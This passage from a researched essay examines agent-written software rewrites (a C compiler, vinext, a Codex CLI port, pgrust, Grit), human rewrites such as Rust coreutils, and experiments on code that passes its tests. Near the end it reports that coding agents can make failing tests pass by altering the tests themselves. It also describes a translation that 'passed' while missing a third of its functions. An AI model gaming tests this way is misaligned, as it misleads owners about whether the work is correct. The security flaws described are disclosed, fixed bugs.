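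2. If the resulting kernel worked, the script counted the selected files as sound.
3. If the kernel failed, the script switched some of those files back to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down where the fault was.

Each agent could now look for a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together, although each file worked without the other, and finding these pairs took a further search.

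The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as large programs such as the database Postgres, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But Carlini says it can't yet replace a real compiler. It fails to build some projects, and the code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of producing a program, were still buggy. For one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, the compiler's output was over 60 kB, above Linux's 32 kB limit, so it calls GCC instead.

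Near the end, new features and bug fixes often broke working code. Carlini added automatic tests to stop such changes, but he still couldn't remove several limitations and concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. A project at this stage is hard to maintain, even if its test results look excellent.

Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, was generally impressed by the code. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes tools for testing compilers, became curious after seeing worrying results on the project's issue page. Someone had used two of the group's tools, Csmith and YARPGen, to generate random C programs. The new compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, silently turning correct source code into programs that did the wrong thing.

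One program that failed in Regehr's own tests divides 3,357,492,005 by 3. The number fits in 32 bits only if the compiler treats it as unsigned (never negative). A compiler that treats it as signed reads it as −937,475,291 and gets a negative answer. Most of the bugs Regehr found involved similar confusion about a number's sign or width. He thinks someone would make these mistakes if they wrote a compiler without reading the C standard carefully, and says his group never found one like them in GCC.

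These failure rates show that a compiler can pass nearly every test in a respected suite and still get basic arithmetic wrong. They aren't comparable with the 99% from the test suites, because random programs combine features in ways that people rarely do.

Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the bug and add a test. After 11 fixes, each tool tested the compiler overnight on about 200,000 programs and found no failures. He had thought the agents' compiler might be too specialised for its original tests to ever handle C in general, and these runs are evidence against that. But the tools generate only a subset of C, and he expects more such bugs in the rest of the language. He also didn't try to understand the code, so he doesn't know whether the fixes are good beyond seeming to work.

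### vinext: borrowed tests and missing protections

Vercel develops Next.js, a popular framework for building websites, and competes with Cloudflare in selling hosting. Cloudflare had trouble running Next.js sites on its own platform, so it built vinext, which offers website developers the same functions as Next.js but with new code. In *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*, Faulkner says he directed the work alone, in over 800 agent sessions that cost about $1,100.

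Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, then assigned tasks one at a time. If the tests passed, he merged the code, and if they failed, the model got the errors and tried again. Agents also reviewed the changes and responded to review comments. He had to correct course regularly because the model would confidently write code that didn't match Next.js's behavior. When vinext was announced, it had over 1,700 tests plus 380 that ran in a browser, some ported from Next.js's own suite. Faulkner called vinext experimental and advised caution, but also said that CIO.gov, a US government site in beta, was already using it in production.

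He put coverage at 94% of the Next.js interface. A critic, feedthejim, who writes as one of Next.js's developers, replied that this was a score on a 52-item checklist that counted partial support. On such a list, 94% would be 49 items. By comparison, the Next.js test suite has 13,708 cases.

On 27 February, two weeks after the first commit, the security company Hacktron published the results of an automated scan in *vinext* (2026). The scan produced 45 findings, and a researcher confirmed 24 by hand, including four rated critical and seven rated high. Several findings show why the tests had passed.

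The worst flaws could give one visitor another visitor's session. The code was meant to keep each request's data separate, but on Cloudflare's platform it fell back to one object shared by all requests. If one request paused, the next could overwrite its data, and the first visitor might then receive a page with the second visitor's details. The tests never triggered this because they sent one request at a time.

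Another flaw let visitors bypass a login check. Websites often use middleware, code that runs before a page loads, to decide who may see it. Web addresses can contain coded characters, where `%61` stands for "a" and `%25` for the percent sign. Next.js decodes an address once and uses the result everywhere, but vinext decoded it twice, with the middleware in between:

```
request:               /%2561dmin
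after one decoding:    /%61dmin     (address that the middleware checks)
after two decodings:   /admin       (address of the page that vinext serves)
```

The middleware protected only addresses that start with `/admin`, so it missed `/%61dmin`. Each piece of code was reasonable by itself, so a test of either piece would have passed.

The third flaw is the best example of knowledge lost in a rewrite. Vinext reused saved responses for later requests to the same address but ignored the part of each request that identifies the user, so it could send one person's profile to all later visitors to that address. Next.js has a rule against this. According to Hacktron, the Next.js developers added the rule after incidents in production, and it appears in neither the documentation nor the tests. A port might have carried the rule over from the old source.

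Outsiders found more vulnerabilities in vinext. Vercel's chief executive, who posts as rauchg, announced seven, two of them critical. *How we found and fixed a critical auth bypass* (Sanglé-Ferrière, 2026) describes a login check that worked during development but disappeared when developers built the site for production. Newer Next.js sites can put such a check in a function named "proxy", but vinext's production code never looked for that name.

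Next.js has a test for files that lack the expected function, but Cloudflare's developers hadn't ported it. *Systematic audit of Next.js test suite (file-by-file)*, by the vinext maintainer southpolesteve, explains that the developers had started from a list of vinext's features and looked for a relevant test for each. Middleware already had tests, so nobody opened the folder that contained this one. He proposed going through the old suite folder by folder, starting with tests of error handling. One section alone has more than 365 folders. The same approach makes sense for any reimplementation, though it wouldn't have revealed the caching rule.

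None of these critics is neutral. Vercel is a competitor, which led PentesterLab (2026) to joke about "spite-auditing". Hacktron and Sanglé-Ferrière's company, cubic, sell tools that look for such bugs. The evidence for these bugs is still strong, since Hacktron published working demonstrations and vinext's developers fixed the flaws. Claims about the total number of bugs, such as cubic's "hundreds", deserve more caution.

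The first version of vinext took one week, but *Cloudflare's vinext project reaches beta 1* reports that the first beta came some 20 weeks after the announcement. By August, Cloudflare recommended vinext as the default way to run Next.js sites on its platform. Next.js has had security flaws of its own, and Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that vinext lacks some of the features involved in those disclosed in May.

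### Codex CLI: similar scores from different behaviour

*From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes a port of Codex CLI, the terminal program for OpenAI's coding agent, from Rust to Python at JP Morgan Chase. It gives the size of the original as 648,789 lines and that of the port as about 41,000 in one place and 52,685 in another. The Rust figure is probably too high, because it includes two modules, "agent" and "core", that are each listed with exactly 181,903 lines of Rust and 2,519 tests. If this is the same code counted twice, the original had about 467,000 lines.

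A language model translated the program module by module, starting with the modules that others depend on. For each module, it received the Rust source, the Rust tests and the surrounding Python code. Most of the work happened from 25 to 27 March 2026. The paper doesn't give the cost and gives few details about how closely people directed the model.

The port passed 2,621 unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. Wang and Sengupta then ran it on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 tasks such as compiling a kernel or training a model, and it solved none of them. It failed because the adapter that connected it to the benchmark bypassed most of the translated agent. The score is therefore weak evidence about the translation, though Wang and Sengupta present it as evidence that benchmarks find what unit tests miss.

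The other examples are more convincing. The port sent OpenAI's servers a tool description in a format they rejected, so every request fell back to an older interface, and the unit tests didn't catch this. The port also ended a task without writing anything if the model produced a certain kind of invalid response. After several rounds of fixes, the port solved 34 of the 80 tasks, and the Rust version solved 38. On 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports from open-source projects, the port solved 59 and the Rust version solved 56.

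Wang and Sengupta call this near-parity and write that each benchmark score "directly measures functional equivalence". It doesn't, as the results for individual Terminal-Bench tasks show:

| | Python solved | Python failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rust solved** | 25 | 13 |
| **Rust failed** | 9 | 33 |

The two versions had different outcomes on 22 of the 80 tasks. Two programs could each solve 40 tasks and have none in common. Wang and Sengupta attribute the differences to randomness in the language model and small differences in the environment. That may be right, but testing it would require running the Rust version twice and counting the tasks whose outcomes changed. If the two Rust runs also differed on about 22 tasks, the port would be behaving normally.

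This randomness also makes the scores imprecise. Either a fair coin or a mildly biased one could easily split 13 to 9 in 22 tosses. By a rough calculation, these results are compatible with a true gap anywhere from 6 percentage points in Python's favour to 16 in Rust's. The port's score fell from 45% to 42.5% after the developers fixed a crash, though the fix presumably didn't make the port worse.

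Even a perfectly precise score would leave much of the program unchecked, because the language model may work around a broken tool. At one stage, the port's memory feature failed after every completed turn because it requested a model that didn't exist, yet the agent could still finish tasks. The Terminal-Bench runs also turned off the sandbox, which limits the files and networks the agent's commands can reach. This makes sense in a disposable test environment, but a port whose sandbox blocked nothing would have got the same score, and the sandbox may matter more to a bank than a few benchmark points.

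### Postgres and Git

Agents have also rewritten two programs in which an error could make users lose data. One is a Rust version of the Postgres database called pgrust. Its developer, malisper, reports in *pgrust* that agents wrote 250,000 lines in the first two weeks and that the result passed a third of Postgres's roughly 50,000 regression tests. According to an outside review by vonng, he then ran a dozen to twenty agents at a time for $1,600 a month. In early May, he announced a pass rate of 96%.

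That codebase was archived on 23 June. By July the project claimed that all 46,066 queries in the core regression suite passed, apparently with new code. pgrust also passes Postgres's isolation tests, which check that simultaneous transactions don't interfere with each other. But malisper says in *pgrust passes 100% of the Postgres regression tests* that it isn't ready for production. pgrust can start from an existing Postgres data directory, so a mistake could damage real data, and passing the regression suite doesn't show that the data would survive a power cut during a write.

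Grit is a Rust version of Git, the version-control system that most programmers use. The subtitle of Chacon's *Grit* claims that it passes the entire Git test suite. The project's readme says that it passes over 42,000 tests and that passing all of them is still a goal, so the two statements may date from different stages. The readme also warns that nobody has really used Grit yet and that it may be "completely broken in ways that are not exercised in the test suite".

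### What the reports leave out

| Case | New code | Time and model cost | Human direction | Checked against | Known problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibJS front end | 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks; cost not given | Hundreds of small prompts | Old version's syntax trees and bytecode | None reported by Kling |
| C compiler | 100,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks; just under $20,000 | Carlini designed the tests; agents chose tasks | Test suites; kernels partly built with GCC | Late fixes broke features; Regehr found 11 bugs |
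| vinext | Size not given | Under 1 week; about $1,100 | One person planned and corrected | Over 2,000 tests, some from Next.js | Hacktron confirmed 24 findings; others found more |
| Codex CLI port | 41,000 or 52,685 lines of Python | Mostly 3 days; cost not given | Little detail | 2,621 unit tests; benchmark scores | Rejected requests, crashes and a dead memory feature |
| pgrust | 250,000 lines in the first attempt | April to July; $1,600 a month at one stage | One developer ran up to 20 agents | Postgres's regression and isolation tests | First codebase archived; not ready for production |
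| Grit | Size not given | Not given | Agents wrote nearly all of it | Over 42,000 of Git's tests | No real use yet |

LibJS relied on the closest comparison and has the cleanest record, but it was also the smallest and most closely supervised project, so the check alone can't explain the result. Outsiders also put far more effort into attacking vinext and the C compiler than most new software receives, and a similar search might find more faults in LibJS.

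Every main account comes from someone who worked on the project, and several of their employers gain from a good result. Anthropic sells the model that wrote the compiler, and Cloudflare sells the hosting that vinext makes easier to use. The writers are often open about faults, as Carlini and the Grit developers are, but they decide what to measure and when to publish.

Failures appear in these accounts mostly as background to a later success. Faulkner mentions that Cloudflare had tried to rebuild Next.js once before, and Carlini says that earlier Claude models could barely produce a working compiler. A team that spends $20,000 on agents and gets nothing usable has little reason to write about it. These cases therefore show that such rewrites are possible, but an owner can't use them to estimate how likely the next one is to work.

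The follow-up periods are also short. Kling published his results soon after finishing the port, and Regehr tested the compiler less than a month after Carlini's announcement. Even vinext, which has the longest public record of the four projects from February and March, had been in use for only about six months by August.

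## What rewrites by people have got wrong

Faults in rewrites by people show which risks come from rewriting itself rather than from using agents. One of the best-documented recent cases is Ubuntu's replacement of GNU coreutils, which provides basic Linux commands such as `ls`, `cp` and `date`. Many scripts use these commands to make backups, install software and delete files, often as root, the administrator account with full control of the system.

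The replacement, uutils, is a Rust reimplementation that dates back to 2013. Its README that year gave learning Rust as one of the project's purposes, according to a user who quotes it on Hacker News. In LWN's *Comments on "Date bug affects Ubuntu 25.10 automatic updates"* (2025), a reader called ballombe blames the new bugs on the choice of licence. The uutils developers wanted a more permissive licence than GNU's, so they couldn't simply port the C code. A port would probably have kept more of the old behaviour, although Bun's regressions show that ports bring new bugs too.

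Ubuntu planned to make uutils the default in version 25.10, in October 2025, and then, if the conditions were right, in the long-term support release 26.04. At that point, the uutils developers knew that it didn't yet pass all of GNU's tests. Ubuntu 25.10 kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files.

### A date command that stopped updates

The command `date -r file` should print the time when a file last changed. In Ubuntu 25.10, the Rust coreutils version printed the current time instead. Ubuntu's daily update script uses the age of a timestamp file to decide whether updates are due. Because of the bug, the file always looked new, so automatic upgrades never ran (Rainer-Harbach, 2025, *rust coreutils "date -r file" returns a wrong date*). Some backup scripts skipped their work for the same reason.

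OSTechNix reports that the option parser in uutils accepted `-r`, but the developers hadn't connected it to any code, so the update check failed silently. An LWN reader, geofft, points out that an error message would have exposed the gap much sooner. Rust's compiler warns about unused variables, but uutils fetches each option by name from a collection of parsed options, so the compiler can't detect that no code uses this one.

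A uutils contributor had reported the missing feature on 12 September, and the project merged a fix two days later. Ubuntu had already copied the code by then, and it released 25.10 on 9 October without the fix. A user reported the wrong dates on 16 October, but nobody connected them with updates for another week.

The fault also prevented affected machines from installing the fix automatically. In *Unattended upgrades broken in 25.10 due to Rust coreutils date bug* (2025), Rainer-Harbach asked how these machines would receive the new version. That evening Klode (2025), in *Enabling updates on Ubuntu 25.10 systems*, told users to install it by hand. The fault affected desktops, servers, cloud machines and container images.

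Another surprise involved `true`, a command that does nothing and reports success. Administrators sometimes disable a script by replacing it with a link to `true`. Ubuntu's uutils commands are all one program, which uses the name it was called by to choose which command to run. When it was called through a link named after the old script, it looked for a command of that name and found none. The developers wouldn't have learned about this from any manual for `true`, and it's a good example of Hyrum's law. In May 2026, *Move all utilities to use rust-coreutils as provider* (Johnsson, 2026) still listed `true` among the commands that Ubuntu took from GNU.

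### What the auditors found

Canonical's own review raised serious concerns early on, so the company hired the security firm Zellic. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, Zellic examined the most security-sensitive commands from December 2025 to January 2026 and found 73 issues, then examined the rest in February and March and found 40. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 7 of the 73 issues as critical, 11 as high, 29 as medium and 26 as low.

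Canonical published 44 of the issues as CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026) reproduces the descriptions. Twelve of the 44 involve a race, in which another user can interfere between two steps of a command. Five more involve text that isn't valid UTF-8, the encoding Rust uses for ordinary strings. For example, `comm`, which compares two files, replaced bytes it couldn't decode, corrupting its output.

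Many of the others are plain differences from GNU:

- `kill -1` without a process number should produce an error. In uutils it told every process the user could see to stop.
- `chmod -R`, which changes permissions throughout a folder, reported success if it succeeded on the last file, whatever had happened to the others.
- `rm -rf ./` deleted the contents of the current folder, although `rm` correctly refused the equivalent `rm -rf .`.

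corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* singles out a flaw in `chroot` as the worst. This command confines a program to one folder, which the program then sees as the whole file system. The uutils version entered the folder first and looked up the user's name afterwards. The lookup could load a library from inside the folder, so anyone able to plant a file there could run code as root. GNU's version looks up the name before it enters. The two steps are harmless in that order, and a translator who didn't know the reason for it might well swap them.

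On Hacker News, a user called wahern argues that the uutils developers knew Rust but lacked experience with Unix, and that GNU's developers had worked through most of these problems decades ago. Spolsky warned about losing this kind of knowledge in a rewrite, and here the loss had security consequences.

### How another user can win a race

The race in `install` shows why such faults get past both the tests and the compiler. This command puts a new file in place, often as root. In simplified form, the uutils code did the following:

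```
remove_file(path)              // delete the old file
new = File::create(path)       // create or open a file at the same path
copy(source, new)
```

Suppose that root is installing a program at `/srv/tools/report`, and that an ordinary user, Eve, may also write to the folder `/srv/tools`.

1. `install` deletes the old file at `/srv/tools/report`.
2. Before the next line runs, Eve creates a symbolic link with the same name. A symbolic link is a small file that redirects to another path, and hers points to `/etc/shadow`, where the system keeps password hashes.
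3. `install` asks to create `/srv/tools/report`. The kernel, the core of the operating system, looks up the name again, finds the link and follows it.
4. Because `install` runs as root, the kernel allows it to empty `/etc/shadow` and write the new program there.

Eve couldn't have changed `/etc/shadow` herself. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, because the program acts on something that may have changed since it was checked. The fix is to create the file only if nothing already exists at that path, so the request fails if Eve has put a link there.

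An ordinary test would run `install` in a folder that nothing else is using, then check that the new file has the right contents. It would pass, because the command works correctly when Eve doesn't interfere. To catch the fault, a test would need a second process that swaps the file in the brief gap between the two steps, and somebody would have to suspect the gap to write such a test.

Comparing results with GNU's version wouldn't help either. Funk shows this with `mkfifo`, which creates a named pipe that programs use to exchange data. He asked both versions for a pipe that only its owner could use, and recorded their requests to the kernel. GNU's version created the pipe with the right permissions. The uutils version created it with access for everyone, then restricted whatever was at that path. Between those two steps, Eve could have swapped the pipe for a link. Both runs ended with the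 same pipe and permissions.

Rust's compiler checks how a program handles its own memory. It can't detect that Eve has changed the file a path refers to between two lookups. corrode suggests that such races are somewhat easier to avoid in C, where programmers tend to open a file or folder once and keep using that handle. The most convenient functions in Rust's standard library take a path and look it up each time. A rewrite in Rust can therefore make memory faults much rarer but these races more likely.

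### Old code has a cost too

Ubuntu shipped uutils in 26.04 LTS anyway, but kept GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm`. It said the project had resolved the vast majority of the issues. Funk found three of the published flaws in a fully updated copy of 26.04, though he works on GNU coreutils and admits he may overestimate their impact. By mid-May, Ubuntu's own records also showed an incomplete repair. *CVE-2026-35355* (2026) listed 26.04 as safe from the `install` race, but *CVE-2026-35360* (2026) listed it as vulnerable to a similar race in `touch`.

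Rudra (2026) reports in *Ubuntu's Rustification Has a New Milestone! Coreutils Migration is Complete* that Ubuntu switched the last three commands to the Rust versions in September, for version 26.10. According to a report quoted by Holwerda (2026) in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, the uutils developers had by then fixed the race conditions that had delayed the switch.

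The audit also supports the case for Rust. corrode notes that it found no buffer overflow, use-after-free or other memory error. GNU coreutils, after some 40 years of use and repair, was still fixing such errors in 2025 and 2026. One was a buffer overflow in `pwd`, which prints the current folder's path, when that path was extremely long. corrode also claims that the Rust version has never shipped a memory error, but that is too strong. On Hacker News, Funk links to an advisory for one, which another user says the project fixed long before Ubuntu adopted the Rust version.

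An owner who keeps old C code also keeps its undiscovered memory errors, which age alone won't remove. How much that matters depends on the program. `pwd` rarely handles untrusted data, while a runtime or an image decoder handles it constantly. Rewriting coreutils probably improved security only modestly, and it gave users new bugs and slower commands. An LWN reader, pixelbeat, ran `true` 10,000 times, which took about 9 seconds with GNU's version and 22 with uutils. When he built GNU's tools as one combined program, they took almost as long as uutils, so most of the slowdown came from combining the tools rather than from Rust.

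A rewrite also depends on outside code. A user on Ubuntu's forum counted 409 folders of outside Rust packages in the source of uutils 0.8.0 and asked whether anyone had audited them. Zellic said in its report that it hadn't evaluated the build process or the distribution's packaging. Bun has the same problem with its C and C++ libraries. Any fault in a library that both versions use will remain after the rewrite, even if every translated line is correct.

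### Two outages at Cloudflare

Many websites receive their traffic through Cloudflare's proxies, programs that inspect each request and pass it on. In November 2025 the company was replacing its old proxy, FL, with FL2, a new one written in Rust. On 18 November much of its network began returning error pages.

Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which went into a file that the proxies use to tell bots from people. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, while Hackaday's *How One Uncaught Rust Exception Took Out Cloudflare* (2025) says it grew from about 60 features to over 200. The new proxy reserved memory for a limited number of features, and the file exceeded that limit.

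The code detected the problem and produced an error. But the next step used `unwrap`, a Rust function that takes the value out of a successful result and stops the program if the result is an error. Programmers use it where they're confident that no error can occur. Willison (2025) quotes the panic message, which shows that a worker in FL2 stopped this way. Stopping preserved memory safety, because it kept the program from continuing in a bad state, but it still caused an outage for websites behind the proxy.

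The old proxy also mishandled the file, but its failure was milder and harder to notice. Customers using it didn't see these errors. Instead, it gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots could turn away real visitors.

On 5 December the fault was in the old proxy instead. During another configuration change, its Lua code tried to use a value that didn't exist. The fault had gone unnoticed for years. Rust makes programmers deal with a possibly missing value before they use it, and the new proxy didn't have the fault.

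The two outages show that a new program can fail on input that the old one tolerates, and that old code can contain faults even after years of service, because a rare combination of settings can cause a line to run for the first time. Two outages aren't enough to establish which proxy is more reliable. Both began with a change to the proxy's environment, which a test suite with a fixed configuration wouldn't reproduce. Running two independent versions limited the damage, since each fault caused errors only for customers on the affected version.

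### A false assumption in Rust Binder

Android's apps and system services communicate through Binder, a driver in the Linux kernel. Google's developers spent years on a Rust version, and Linux 6.18 included it alongside the C driver in late 2025. Within weeks, the kernel project published CVE-2025-68260, a vulnerability in the Rust driver and the first CVE for Rust code in Linux.

The fault was in an unsafe block that removed an item from a list. According to a comment above the block, this was safe because the item was either in that list or in no list. But another part of the driver moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock that kept other threads away, and then went through the items. If a second thread removed an item during this last step, both threads changed the same links between items, which could corrupt memory and crash the kernel.

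The comment was reasonable for the function beneath it but false for the program as a whole. A reviewer could easily have agreed with both the block and its comment. Bun's port has about 13,000 uses of `unsafe`, so its reviewers face the same kind of question far more often.

### What agents change

People rewriting software have left options unfinished, written code that stops the program on unexpected input, and forgotten why two steps come in a certain order. The agents' rewrites contain similar faults, such as the placeholder in Bun's filename table and the missing login check in vinext. The compiler and the tests miss these faults for the same reasons whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

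Faults reach users faster when agents do the rewriting. uutils had been public for twelve years before Ubuntu made it the default, and contributors kept finding gaps in it during that time. Bun's port went from first draft to main branch in eleven days. Even if agents make fewer mistakes per line than people do, users receive them all at once, and finding them still takes time. Even on a widely used operating system, the `date` fault took a week to report and another week to understand.

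A rewrite by people also leaves behind people who know the code. A uutils contributor found and fixed the missing option before Ubuntu's users ran into it, and geofft could later reconstruct what happened from the project's public discussion. After a rewrite by agents, there may be nobody who remembers choosing a particular function or considering an alternative. This is less of a problem for a close port like Bun's than for a reimplementation like vinext.

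Speed can also help with repairs. corrode advises Rust developers to search their code for the patterns behind the uutils flaws, such as careless calls to `unwrap` and files created by path. Agents could search a million lines in a day and correct every instance they find. But somebody has to recognise the patterns first, and Canonical had to hire outside auditors to do that, after the commands had reached its users.

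## Experiments on code that passes its tests

An audit like the one Canonical paid for shows what went wrong in one rewrite, while experiments can estimate how often such problems occur. To learn how far a passing result can be trusted, researchers give an agent dozens or hundreds of programs or bugs, collect the code that passes its tests, and measure how much of it fails a stricter check, such as tests the agent never saw or review by the software's maintainers.

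### Translating small programs

Several recent experiments on translating C into Rust use CRUST-Bench, a collection of 100 C projects from public repositories. Each project comes with tests and a handwritten Rust interface, which lists the functions the translation must provide.

*Translator vs. Challenger* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called TRAIL on all 100 projects. One agent translates the code and repairs it. When a repair works, the system records the lesson as a rule for later translations. A second agent, the challenger, writes small C programs designed to break the rule, and a third agent revises the rule. For example, one C project kept short texts in fixed-length arrays and filled the unused space with zeros. The first version of the rule preserved the array's length. The challenger showed that these zeros could then appear in the Rust text, so the revised rule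 ends the text at the first zero.

With GPT-5.4-mini, a compact model from OpenAI, 69 of the 100 translations passed all their tests. With the other two models, 67 and 54 passed. Without rules or repair, the counts for the three models were only 24, 25 and 14. The challenger's attacks on the rules accounted for 5 to 13 of each model's successes. Stronger models would probably do better.

*ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on 24 projects chosen from CRUST-Bench, most with more than 1,000 lines of code. The system sorts the functions so that the agent translates each one after the functions it calls. After every step, ordinary software, rather than the agent, checks that the function exists and the project compiles. With an open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, 22 of the 24 translations passed all their tests.

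The largest of these experiments covers 118 projects and four pairs of languages, including Java to Python and Go to Rust. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and divided the work among four agents, which analyse the project, plan the translation, write it and validate it. A project took 57 minutes and cost $15.30 on average. The resulting code passed 86.5% of the tests the researchers used for the final score. When the same model got the whole job in a single prompt, its code passed only about 25%, so the way a model is used can matter as much as the choice of model.

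The programs in these experiments are very different from a production runtime. The 118 projects average 1,975 lines and total 233,057, less than half of Bun's Zig code. Bun also has many threads, but Farrukh and colleagues left out multi-threaded programs because their behaviour can vary from run to run.

A program's structure, as well as its size, can make it hard to rewrite. ORBIT had more trouble with LTRE, a 1,212-line program that turns text patterns into state machines, than with a communications library more than twice as long. The library's parts do separate jobs, so an agent can check each one by itself. LTRE works in stages, and a mistake in one stage spoils all the later ones. A runtime is more like LTRE because some parts, such as the garbage collector, affect nearly everything else.

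The benchmark programs are also less thoroughly tested than Bun. Ibrahimzada and colleagues count 623 tests for the 108,728 lines of CRUST-Bench, or one per 175 lines. Bun's Linux suite has about one test per nine lines of Zig. Passing Bun's suite is therefore better evidence, per line of code, that a rewrite is correct than passing CRUST-Bench's tests.

Results from different papers can conflict, even on the same benchmark. C2Rust is an older tool that translates C by fixed rules, without a language model. Wang and colleagues report that 98 of its 100 translations passed all their tests, but Farrukh and colleagues report that only 5 of its translations passed when they tried it on 24 programs from the same benchmark. A subset can't have 19 failures if the whole benchmark has two, so the two teams presumably set up the tool or the tests differently. A gap of even twenty percentage points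 between papers is therefore not a good reason for an owner to choose one system over another.

### When the agent also translates the tests

A library written in C often has tests written in C, which also need translating. If the same agent translates both, one misunderstanding can affect both the code and the test that should have caught it. When a translated test fails, the agent can make it pass by changing either the code or the test. Bun's port mostly avoided these problems because its existing suite could test the Rust version.

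The ReCodeAgent experiment gives some idea of the size of the effect. In 18 of the projects, the agents translated the developers' 1,484 tests themselves, and the new code passed 1,456 of them (98.1%). It passed 1,381 (93.1%) of the versions that people had checked, which the researchers kept hidden until the agents had finished. The 86.5% figure above also comes from checked tests, but it isn't comparable with the 98.1% because it includes the harder CRUST-Bench projects.

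Even this smaller gap is partly due to an error in the checked tests. Of the 103 failures, 57 were in a library for reading tables, where Ibrahimzada and colleagues found that a checked test had been mistranslated and passed a list to a function that expected two pieces of text. A library for reading command-line options is a cleaner example. Its code passed all 381 of the agents' tests but failed 21 of the checked ones. Ibrahimzada and colleagues don't say how many of those 21 failures were due to faults in the code.

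It's hard to tell automatically whether a translated test is as good as the original. Of the tests the agents translated, 99.3% had the same number of assertions as the originals, and every expected value that the researchers compared was the same. But two people who examined 174 of the tests put the accuracy at 88%.

A faithfully translated test can also keep the original test's weakness. One Go library splits a person's name into its parts, and its developers had tested it on the input "I am a Popsicle". The translated test checked only that the function didn't crash, so it passed even though the translated function returned the wrong full name. The researchers noticed the error when they compared the function's output with the original's.

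The agents also wrote 3,642 new tests for functions that the old ones didn't reach, which raised coverage from 71% to 85% of the code. The code passed 99.6% of the new tests, but that is limited evidence that it is correct, because the agents could change the code or the tests until the tests passed. Two people inspected a sample of 502 new tests and judged 71% of them to be effective tests of previously untested code.

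The most striking result comes from LTRE. Farrukh and colleagues had the same agent and model translate it in four ways, with more and more help:

| Help given to the agent | C functions fully translated | C test cases translated | All tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for the whole job | 64.4% | 3.0% | Yes |
| One function at a time | 82.2% | 12.2% | Yes |
| Also an outline in Rust, with tests | 93.3% | Supplied | Yes |
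| Also a list matching C functions to Rust ones | 100% | Supplied | No |

The best translation in this table is the only one that failed its tests. The worst one passed, despite leaving out more than a third of the functions. It had only 12 tests in place of about 450 C test cases, and some of those passed only because they ran unfinished code. The table covers a single program, and each row may be a single run, but it shows why "all tests pass" means little unless somebody has also counted the tests and the functions. Sumner did count Bun's tests.

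Farrukh and colleagues also tried their system on tests that it couldn't see. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs a programme called TRACTOR for translating C into Rust and hides the test inputs from the translation systems. The researchers took 13 of the programs that had caused the most failures for other teams and wrote their own tests to guide the agents. Nine translations passed all of DARPA's tests, two passed some and two passed none. This is worse than 22 out of 24, but the researchers chose these programs for their difficulty, so the hidden tests may not be the reason.

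The researchers traced several of the failures to C and Rust functions that look equivalent but behave differently. C's `pow` raises a number to a power with 64-bit precision, even if the inputs have only 32 bits. The agent replaced it with a 32-bit Rust function, which gave slightly different results for some inputs. Another C program printed text with `fputs`, which stops at the first zero byte, and the agent replaced it with `write_all`, which writes every byte. Sumner attributes most of Bun's regressions to the same cause, although a different model did that translation. Owners could therefore list such pairs for each combination of languages and search for them.

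### Unsafe code that passes

The usual reason for moving from C to Rust is memory safety, and ordinary tests hardly measure it. *ENCRUST* (2026) reports results for several Unix commands, including `cat`, `head` and `pwd`. The paper's system and C2Rust both produced versions that passed 100% of the tests:

| Command | Unsafe lines from C2Rust | Unsafe lines from ENCRUST |
|---|---|---|
| `cat` | 5,625 | 3,407 |
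| `head` | 6,245 | 2,244 |
| `pwd` | 4,201 | 1,180 |

C2Rust copies C's memory handling almost unchanged, so its output can contain the same memory errors as the original. The test score is the same whether a command has 1,180 unsafe lines or 6,245. Removing unsafe code can also break a program. A third system in the comparison left fewer unsafe lines in `cat` than the other two, but its version scored 0% on the tests.

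Systems that translate directly with a language model leave much less unsafe code. On average, about 0.1% of ORBIT's lines were unsafe, compared with 70% of C2Rust's. With TRAIL, between 95% and 98% of functions contained no unsafe block. Bun's share, 3.5% of lines, falls between ORBIT's and C2Rust's, partly because Bun has to call C and C++ libraries, while ORBIT's design avoids such calls.

A program without memory errors can still be insecure, as the audits of the Rust coreutils showed. ORBIT and TRAIL score translations on tests and unsafe code, but neither includes attacks on the translated program, so a translation with a race condition like the one in `install` could get full marks on both. These scores therefore provide little evidence about the security of software that handles hostile input.

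### Patches checked against the developers' own

Researchers have studied bug fixes more closely than translations. SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that Wang and Sengupta used to test their port of Codex CLI, contains 500 problems that developers had already solved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent sees the bug report and the old code, writes a patch (a small change to the code), and succeeds if the patch passes the tests that the original developer added or changed.

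Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 successful patches by three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed when fixing the issue. When the researchers ran the projects' other tests, 68 patches (7.8%) failed some of them. An owner can catch such failures by running the whole test suite, as Bun's team did.

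They then looked for differences that no existing test reveals. Their tool, PatchDiff, works as follows:

1. It finds functions that the patch affects and that existing tests call directly.
2. It shows a language model both patches, the agent's and the developer's, and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other.
3. It runs each test 20 times with each patch, and discards it if the side that should pass ever fails.

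PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Running all the developers' tests would have missed 215 of these. The tool used GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model even then, so such a comparison needn't be expensive.

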